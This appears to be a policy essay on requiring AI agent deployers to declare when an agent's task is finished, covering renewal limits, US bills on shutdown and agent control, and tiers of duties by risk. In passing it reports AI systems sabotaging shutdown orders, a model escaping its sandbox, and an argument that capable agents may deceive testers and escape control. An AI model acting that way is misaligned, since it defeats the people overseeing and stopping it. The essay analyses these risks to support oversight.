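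These limits depend on a definition of "successive". In *Adeneler* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice considered workers at the Greek milk organisation ELOG whose contracts lasted eight months each, with gaps of 22 days to almost eleven months. Greek law treated contracts as successive only if no more than 20 working days separated them, so an employer could send a worker away for slightly longer, rehire the same person and restart the count. The Court ruled that this definition breached the agreement, because workers would often have no choice but to accept such a break. Greece had meanwhile extended the gap to three months, which the Court later accepted in general.

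Gaps would be an even weaker test for agents than for workers. An employer loses a month's work by sending a worker home for a month, but almost nothing by pausing an agent. Under the old Greek definition, a firm could run its invoice agent for 60 days, pause it for 29 and repeat the cycle indefinitely. The agent would be active about two-thirds of the time, yet no two runs would count as successive.

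*Adeneler* also held that objective reasons must refer to precise and concrete circumstances of the work, so a general legal permission to use fixed-term contracts isn't enough. By the same standard, "continuing business need" would not justify renewing the invoice agent, but a new batch of 400 overdue invoices might.

A series of renewals can be abusive even if there was a good reason for each one. In *Kücük* (2012), a clerk at a Cologne court had worked under 13 fixed-term contracts over eleven years, each time to replace a colleague on leave. The Court of Justice held that an employer may have a genuine reason for each such contract even if it always needs replacements, but that authorities checking for abuse must also consider the number and total length of the contracts. An inspector who checked an AI agent's renewals only one at a time would miss abuse that shows only in the whole series.

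A common remedy in employment law for renewing a fixed-term contract too often is to treat the worker as permanent. If a deployer renewed an agent's run too often, the law could similarly treat the whole series as one standing deployment rather than as separate tasks, but with an expiry date and a named reviewer.

### A renewal clause for the invoice agent

Combining the two precedents gives rules that the firm could add to its declaration:

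> 7. **Renewal.** Anything the agent starts, including a restarted copy of itself, is part of this run and shares its limits. A run that a person starts later is a renewal if it includes any invoice from Schedule A or sets a target for the same measure of payment. A renewal needs a new declaration signed by the finance director. The declaration must list the target, result, length and complaints of every earlier run and give a specific reason for continuing. Complaints since the last review count across all runs. The agent may not pursue any invoice on more than 120 days in any 365-day period. No renewal may set a target below 30 days for average payment time.

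Counting complaints across runs closes the gap in the complaint rule. If each monthly run attracts four complaints, the fifth now arrives in the second month and pauses the agent.

The 120-day cap applies to any 365-day period, so the firm gains nothing by pausing the agent briefly. If the agent has spent 41 days on its original task, it has 79 left for the 20 open invoices, whether the firm restarts it the next morning or a month later. Europe's Schengen area uses the same method for short-stay visitors, who may stay up to 90 days in any 180-day period. The 120-day figure is arbitrary, as any figure would be without good data on when reminders stop working.

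A finance director who clicks "renew" every month without having to review anything would provide little more protection than a timer, so the clause borrows the wiretap rule that an applicant must report the results so far. The director is still less independent than a judge and has an interest in collecting the money. Requiring a signature for every daily run of an agent like jsweep would be absurd, and nobody would read the forms. One authorisation could cover a quarter's runs, with the same report at the end.

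Another way to manage repeated work is to keep an agent's authority current and easy to withdraw. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) propose "standing delegation" for periodic agents. Each agent keeps working within bounded authority while its policies are refreshed, and its owner can revoke permission. This would help if the firm changed its rules on payment plans halfway through a series. But an owner who has forgotten the agent won't revoke its permission, so the authority also needs an expiry date.

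If renewing under the clause is troublesome, a firm may declare a longer first run or an easier target. It may also give up useful work because nobody has time to fill in the form. The wiretap statute limits the first problem by applying the same thirty-day maximum to original orders and extensions, and a law on agents could do the same.

### When two runs serve the same purpose

All these rules need a way to recognise a renewal. The stated purpose is a poor guide by itself because the deployer writes it. "Collect overdue invoices" in March could become "improve customer payment habits" in April. The wiretap statute avoids this problem by using facts that are easier to check. An application must disclose all known earlier applications that involved any of the same people, facilities or places. The judge can still grant the new order after a match, but will know the history.

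If applied to agents, a broad version of this test would link unrelated runs. For example, a payroll agent and an invoice agent may use the same accounting system but do unrelated work. A rule could therefore require disclosure when two runs share only a system, and treat the later run as a renewal when they share invoices or a measure.

| Later run | Who started it | Overlap | Sensible treatment |
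|---|---|---|---|
| The agent restarts with a cleared memory | The agent | Complete | Part of the same run |
| A subagent negotiates with one customer | The agent | One customer | Part of the same run |
| A new run pursues the last 20 invoices | A person | All 20 invoices | Renewal |
| A run handles a new batch of 400 invoices, with 95% again as the target | A person | Same measure, many of the same customers | Renewal at a constant level |
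| A marketing agent writes to the same customers | A person | Customers only | Separate, but disclosed |
| A sister company buys the open debts and uses the same agent | A person at another firm | All the debts | Renewal, if an inspector can find the connection |

The last case is the hardest to catch because no single firm's records contain the whole series. The constant-level case is mainly a nuisance. The firm has new invoices each month, so the finance director would have an acceptable reason to sign every time, and the clause would mostly keep the totals visible.

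Technical boundaries between runs are no more reliable than stated purposes. *Quine* (2026) describes a system in which each agent runs as an ordinary process. An agent can replace itself with a fresh copy that has an empty memory but keeps its process number and, by default, its instructions. It can also start a child with a new process number and a new mission. If the law counted runs by process number, an agent could replace itself any number of times within one run, whereas counting by cleared memories would make every replacement a new run. The clause avoids this choice by allowing only a person to begin a new count.

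The clause also covers agents whose purpose changes during a run. Shapira and colleagues report that Ash and Flux, during their nine-day exchange, designed a protocol for coordinating agents that nobody had asked for. Under a test based on purpose, the protocol might count as a new project. The clause would treat it as part of the original run, which produced it, so it would stop when that run stopped.

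A limit of 5,000 tool calls also has to cover any agents that the first agent starts. OpenClaw's primary agent, for example, can start subagents, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). A harness can enforce a shared limit by treating each child's budget as a loan from its parent and refusing any loan larger than what the parent has left, as in *L3M* (2026), a design for agents that extend themselves. If the invoice agent lent 400 calls to each of its ten subagents, it would keep 1,000, and the total would still be 5,000.

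When a child in *L3M* retires, its loan returns to the parent. For a legal cap, only the unused part should return, or a parent could use the same 400 calls through one child after another. Two other features of the design suit a completion rule: retiring an agent also retires every agent below it, and no agent can alter the permissions that a human granted at the top. *InterSAGE* (2026) applies a similar principle to credentials. A child's permissions can't exceed its parent's, the system limits how many generations an agent can create, and revoking a parent's credential also revokes the credentials of all its descendants.

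These methods work as long as every agent belongs to the same system. To count linked runs across systems, an inspector needs records that identify each run. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving every agent instance, not just each type of agent, a lasting identifier linked to the person or organisation responsible. Without these identifiers, someone reading the logs could mistake five identical invoice agents for one, or count a restarted agent several times.

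When the invoice agent hands a debt to another company's agent, both companies should sign the record. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three ways of recording such links. Two require only the receiving company's signature, so someone who stole its key could invent a link to the invoice firm. The third also requires the invoice firm's signature, which protects that firm from blame for runs it never authorised. It does much less to expose a firm that wants to hide a renewal, because two companies that both want no record can choose not to sign one. An inspector would then have to start with the customers, who know that the reminders continued.

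## What a law could require, and of which deployments

The renewal clause binds the invoice firm only if a law requires the firm to write a declaration. As of early December 2026, none of the main AI laws and bills in the European Union and the United States appears to do so. Several contain provisions meant to ensure that people can stop an AI system when they need to, but none would make a deployer decide in advance when the system's work is done.

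### Bills about stopping on command

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 will require these systems to have a "stop" button or a similar way for the people overseeing them to interrupt them. A deployer could comply even if nobody ever pressed the button and the agent was still running months after its task ended.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would have the Department of Homeland Security write shutdown rules for the largest AI companies. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off particular users, and shut the whole system down. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", such as an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, or unintended conduct that kills at least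 ten people or does $100 million of damage. The department could then order the company to restrict the system or shut it down. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order. The company would carry out the order itself, according to the news agency Anadolu, so officials could not shut a system down directly.

The bill's covered incidents include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This definition would be easier to apply if deployers declared an end, because a declaration dated before the run would be good evidence of what the operator intended. Without one, an operator could claim afterwards that it had intended all of the agent's actions, or none of them.

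The bill would not cover the invoice firm. It applies only to systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith expects the revenue threshold to exclude everyday deployers. The article also reports that some companies already put similar shutdown terms in their contracts with AI vendors. A buyer could also negotiate a completion clause without waiting for a law.

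Even the Hugging Face breach that prompted the bill might not have counted as a covered incident, because it began in a test and the bill excludes structured testing. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when unfinished bills lapse.

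The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to the invoice firm's situation, because it concerns organisations that use agents. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to publish standards for controlling them. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) lists four subjects: finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and operates it, monitoring it, and revoking its access. NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). In September it was unclear whether the bill had been formally introduced. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on the 9th, but a WLRN comparison from the following week,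 *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, still listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

The planned standards include a machine-readable inventory of agents and a log of their actions that nobody can secretly alter, both of which a completion rule would need. NIST could add fields to each inventory entry for the agent's purpose, completion test and expiry date. According to IANS, Gottheimer compares his scheme to licence plates for cars, much as Zittrain did in 2024. Such a plate would help to identify who runs an agent, but it would not make the agent stop.

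The published summaries of two other proposals also don't mention requiring agents to declare when they are finished. A draft bill summarised by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents. The FRONTIER Act would require the developers of the most advanced models to plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of the act's two main sponsors was rewriting it. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so any of these bills may come back in a different form.

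### Four ways to write the duty

A legislature that wanted a declared end could choose among at least four designs. The 30 days in the table are only an example.

| Design | Who files what | What counts as a breach | How someone proves it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration only | Every deployer writes a completion test and keeps it on file | A missing or incomplete declaration | An inspector asks for the file | Staff time for every deployment |
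| Default time limit | Nobody files anything for runs of up to 30 days; a deployer that wants longer files a completion test and a deadline | Action after day 30 without a declaration, or after the declared end with one | The start date, the log and any saved evidence | Almost nothing for short runs, a working evaluator for long ones |
| Prior approval | The deployer sends a full declaration to a regulator before the start | Running without approval or outside its terms | The inspector compares the log with the approval | Delay, and officials' time |
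| Liability after completion | Nobody files anything in advance | Harm from an action the agent took after its task was done | A court decides when the task ended and what the agent did next | Lawsuits and insurance |

The mildest law would require only a declaration. The invoice firm could declare that its agent is finished at 380 invoices, let it chase all 400, and break no rule. The firm would still have had to think about the number, and a credit manager who noticed the agent had passed 380 could point to the declaration. If the law made declarations public, a firm that ignored its own might also face claims that it had misled its customers.

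Under a default time limit, a deployer that writes a test can run its agent for longer. The invoice firm wants its agent to run for 60 days, so it has to file the declaration, including the halt at 380. A firm that files no declaration must stop its agent on day 30, whatever the count. Neither the firm nor the inspector needs to define "done" for a short run. However, an agent that finishes on day 5 may keep running for another 25 days. Many firms would probably treat 30 days as the normal length, as applicants for wiretaps seem to. The law would also need to limit renewals.

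Prior approval lets a regulator reject a target of "100% paid" before any customer receives a letter. But an official who spends four hours on each application and works 1,600 hours a year can handle only 400. A million applications a year would take 2,500 officials, and they would soon be approving applications without reading them. If only 1% of deployments needed approval, 25 officials would be enough.

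Under liability, the deployer decides when the agent should stop and pays for mistakes. A claimant must connect the harmful action to someone who can pay. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for systems that attribute an agent's actions to a person or legal entity, partly because this helps to establish trust. The claimant must also show that the task was already done, which is hard if nobody wrote down what "done" meant. And if only the declared end counts, a firm can postpone its liability by declaring a target it will never reach. The law could address both problems by treating day 30 as the end unless the deployer had declared an earlier one or received permission for a later one.

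Liability also deters poorly when each person loses very little. Suppose an extra reminder earns the firm £3 on average and takes up five minutes of the customer's time. Hardly anyone would sue over that. If one customer in 50 claimed a fixed sum set by law, the sum would have to exceed £150 to make the reminder unprofitable, since 150 ÷ 50 = 3.

The default time limit seems the best general rule of the four. It is the cheapest to enforce, and only deployers that want a long run would need a completion test, which they can be expected to put some effort into. Prior approval makes sense for a small number of dangerous deployments. A fixed payment for messages sent after the end would give customers, who see the messages first, a reason to report them.

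### Why "every agent" is too many

A duty on every deployer would cover a person who asks an agent to book a table for dinner. If people in a large country started 10 million such runs a day, and each declaration took a minute, the declarations would take about 167,000 hours a day. Most people would click through without reading, as they do with cookie notices. Under a default limit they would have nothing to fill in, because these runs end within minutes.

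A hospital can't declare a finished state for an agent that watches its network for intruders. As with other standing deployments, the hospital can instead declare an expiry date and a reviewer. It should also state what will watch the network if nobody renews the agent in time.

A firm also can't declare an agent it doesn't know about. Gottheimer's office claims that most organisations have no reliable way to count the unauthorised agents in their systems. A paperwork duty would miss the agents that people have forgotten. A time limit built into the harness, or into the passwords and access keys agents use, would stop many of them even if nobody remembered them.

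Agents that people run at home are the hardest to regulate. Anyone can download an open model, one whose weights are free to copy, and run it in a home-made harness, and the model's developer cannot switch that agent off. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt entities that operate or offer the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. That suits a law aimed at large companies, but the same exemption in a completion rule would also exempt Zittrain's forgotten bot that goes on tormenting someone for $500. An exemption should depend on whether the agent contacts or affects other people, whoever runs it.

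Enforcing the rule at home would still be difficult. A law could require anyone who distributes harness software to include a default 30-day limit, but a user who can edit the code can delete it. Email and payment companies are easier to regulate. They could give agents access keys that expire after 30 days unless the account holder confirms they still want the agent. A determined user could give the agent an ordinary password instead, so expiring keys would mainly catch forgetful people, but they would still be useful because the worry is mostly about forgotten agents.

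### Tiers by what an agent can affect

The AI Kill Switch Act covers systems based on how much they cost to build. That makes sense for a law about catastrophes, but a cheap model can send threatening letters as easily as an expensive one. In his Lawfare interview, Zittrain discussed two incidents that didn't involve a large AI model: the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in US share prices, and the Morris worm, a program that spread through the early internet in 1988.

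*Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by their sequences of autonomous actions instead of by the computing power used in training. This is closer to what a completion rule needs, since a long sequence gives an agent more chances to keep acting after its task is done. But 10,000 steps spent tidying a firm's own files may matter less than a single order to cut off a household's electricity. The FRONTIER Act bases its duties on what a system can do, and gives the lightest duties to companies that only use other firms' AI tools (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A completion rule would instead need to give those companies the main duty, because they choose the goal and know when they have reached it.

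A law could instead set tiers by what the agent is able to affect.

| What the agent can affect | Example | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Only the deployer's own files, in ways it can undo | Tidying code on a test server | A limit in the harness, with no declaration |
| Other people's time, money or records | Chasing invoices | Stop after 30 days, or file a completion test and a deadline |
| Health, liberty or essential services | Disconnecting households that haven't paid for electricity | Approval before the start, including a plan for a safe halt |

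An agent's permissions should determine its tier, because an inspector can check them and they don't depend on what the deployer meant to do. If the electricity company's reminder agent also has access to the disconnection system, it belongs in the top tier until the company revokes that access. Most companies would revoke it to avoid the paperwork, which would make the agent safer.

The bottom tier is only as safe as the barrier around the agent. OpenAI's long-horizon model found a way out of its sandbox in an hour, so a capable agent shouldn't count as confined just because its deployer has given it no outside accounts. A deployer could also split a dangerous job among several agents that each have modest permissions, so the law would have to assess linked agents together, just as a limit on tool calls has to cover subagents.

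### What a completion test adds to a time limit

If a clock is so much easier to enforce, a legislature might reasonably leave out the completion test altogether. A simple model gives an idea of what it would lose. Suppose an invoice campaign is equally likely to reach its target on any day from 1 to 60, and the firm would otherwise forget the agent for a year. With a limit of L days, where L is at most 60, the average number of days that the agent works after reaching its target is

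$$\frac{1}{60}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(L-t)=\frac{L(L-1)}{120}$$

| Rule | Campaigns that reach the target | Average days of needless work |
|---|---|---|
| No limit for a year | 100% | 334.5 |
| 60-day limit | 100% | 29.5 |
| 30-day limit | 50% | 7.3 |
| 15-day limit | 25% | 1.8 |
| 60-day limit and a perfect nightly test | 100% | Less than 1 |

The 60-day limit alone removes 91% of the needless days, so the critics are right that a time limit provides most of the benefit for agents that their owners have forgotten. Shortening the limit to 30 days removes most of the rest but cuts off half the campaigns before they succeed. A completion test, if it works, avoids the choice between allowing needless days and cutting campaigns off early.

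The test is more useful when the length of a task is hard to predict, or when each needless day does real harm. If every campaign took about 40 days, a 40-day limit would work almost as well. The test also gives a court or an inspector a fixed purpose to compare later runs against, which a date doesn't.

A law that relied on tests alone would be premature. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* lists open questions about each safety practice it suggests and argues that they need answers before anyone codifies the practices. Tests in programming were often faulty even after experts had reviewed them, which supports that caution. A time limit needs no such research, so a legislature could introduce it first and allow deployers longer runs as their tests improve.

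### Longer runs and early stops

A mandatory test could backfire by keeping agents running longer. An agent that would have given up at 350 invoices might work for another month because its declaration set a target of 380. Claude Code's /goal is designed to keep an agent working in this way.

The wording of the law can reduce the risk. The law should require the agent to stop by the declared end, but never require it to continue until then. A deployer that ends a run early should face no penalty, and the regulator shouldn't count such runs as failures when it looks for unreachable targets. Some firms would still treat the declared number as a quota for their staff and software, and no wording can entirely prevent that.

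Stopping too early can also do harm. If an agent is moving a hospital's patient records and an evaluator wrongly decides that it has finished, doctors may find half the records missing. How sure the evaluator should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Write p for the probability that the task is done, F for the cost of a false stop, and O for the cost of one more needless day. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and continuing for a day has an expected cost of pO, so stopping is better when

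$$p>\frac{F}{F+O}$$

A false stop by the invoice agent might cost £20, because the firm can restart it the next morning, while a needless day might cost customers £40 worth of time. The agent should therefore stop once the probability that its work is finished exceeds one third. If a false stop at the hospital costs £50,000 and a needless day costs £100, the agent there should stop only when that probability exceeds 99.8%. A law that set the same standard of proof for both agents would be wrong for at least one.

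Two ideas in the AI Kill Switch Act would help. The Act would make Homeland Security consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require that companies can move a service to a backup or an earlier version of the system. A completion rule could likewise require the hospital to name its fallback before the agent starts.

The bill also excuses trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A completion rule needs some tolerance, since a message that leaves the server a minute after the halt shouldn't lead to a fine. But 30 days would be far too long. A firm could discover on day 42 that its agent was still writing to customers, call it a technical defect, and avoid a penalty by fixing it on day 72. Two working days would be more reasonable, which is how long the invoice firm already has to write its report.

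### Competitors who keep going

A firm that stops at 95% may make less money than one that doesn't. Suppose the 400 invoices average £800 and an agent could collect a quarter of the value of the last 20. The firm that stops gives up £4,000 out of £320,000, or 1.25%, and somewhat less if its staff ring the remaining customers. This is a small loss, but in a business with thin profits it would discourage firms from stopping voluntarily. A law removes the competitive disadvantage by requiring rivals to stop too.

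Foreign rivals are harder to regulate. Mike Lawler, the other sponsor of the Stop Rogue AI Act, opposes an AI pause because he says other countries would carry on and Americans would end up with "someone else's AI". The argument is weaker against a completion rule, which leaves firms free to build and use any agent they like until its task is done. A legislature could apply the rule to every agent that contacts people in its country, wherever the deployer is based, as the GDPR does for many foreign companies, though collecting a fine abroad would be slow. International agreement doesn't look close either, since Sabin reports that US officials pressed other G20 members in September to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI.

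Firms could also start competing again by raising the threshold. The deployer chooses the number, so a firm whose rival declares 95% may declare 99%. A completion rule makes that choice visible but doesn't prevent it. If a legislature is mainly concerned with how hard firms press debtors, it should limit the number of reminders directly.

### Limits on the model itself

Some researchers would regulate an agent's inclination to keep going rather than how long it runs. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring a model's agency separately from its intelligence, on three scales. Preference rigidity is how consistent a model's preferences are from task to task. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking anyone. Goal persistence is how doggedly it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

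A language model processes text in layers, each of which adds to a long list of numbers that it passes to the next. Earlier research by Chen and colleagues found that simple formulas, called probes, could read a chatbot's estimate of its user's age or education from these numbers, and that changing the numbers changed the estimate. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same for persistence. One probe would read how persistent the model is at the moment, and another would supply the direction in which to push the numbers to change it:

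$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell$$

Here h is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, v is the direction associated with persistence, and α is the strength of the push. A controller would adjust α until the probe's reading matched a target between −1 and 1. If a regulator capped persistence at 0.3 and the reading was 0.6, the controller would push in the direction opposite to v until the reading fell to 0.3. Regulators could test models against such a scale before release, set lower limits for sensitive uses, and ban models above an absolute ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher scores.

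The method might act on the model's inclination to get round its limits, which a harness can't do. But Boddy and Joseph only hypothesise that such probes would work for agency, and they say the approach still needs empirical validation. An inspector would also have to trust that a reading of 0.3 meant the same thing in different models. A deployer that rents a model from another company usually can't see the readings.

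Persistence, as Boddy and Joseph use the term, is also a different fault from failing to stop. A persistent agent won't give up before it succeeds, while a completion rule concerns what an agent does afterwards. The agent that kept creating Excel sheets for a blind user had met no obstacle. A cap on persistence might stop the invoice agent from writing to a bankrupt customer for the tenth time, but it might also make the agent give up at 250 invoices. Boddy and Joseph suggest high persistence for agents in critical infrastructure, where reliability matters. Such an agent could keep trying until its completion test passed and then stop, so a law could use both controls.

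Another proposal is an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work. In 2025 Feng, McDonald and Zhang described five levels according to the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent at every turn to an observer who only watches. A certificate would settle how closely the credit manager must supervise the invoice agent, but not when the agent should stop. One form could cover both the autonomy level and the rule for stopping, and a regulator could allow a higher level to deployers with a reliable completion test.

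Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) go much further in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*. Their concern is long-term planning agents, which pursue a goal over a long period and may therefore have an incentive to deceive people and escape human control. They argue that testing is unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable system, which could behave well while people were watching. They conclude that developers should not be allowed to build such systems, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The controls they discuss include mandatory reporting.

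A completion rule relies on the harness being able to end the run. That is a reasonable assumption for an agent that sends payment reminders, and 3,000 successful trial halts would be good evidence. If Cohen and colleagues are right about more capable systems, the same result would be very weak evidence for one of them, because the agent might halt only when it judged that it was in a trial. A regulator should therefore not accept a declared end as a reason to permit such a system.
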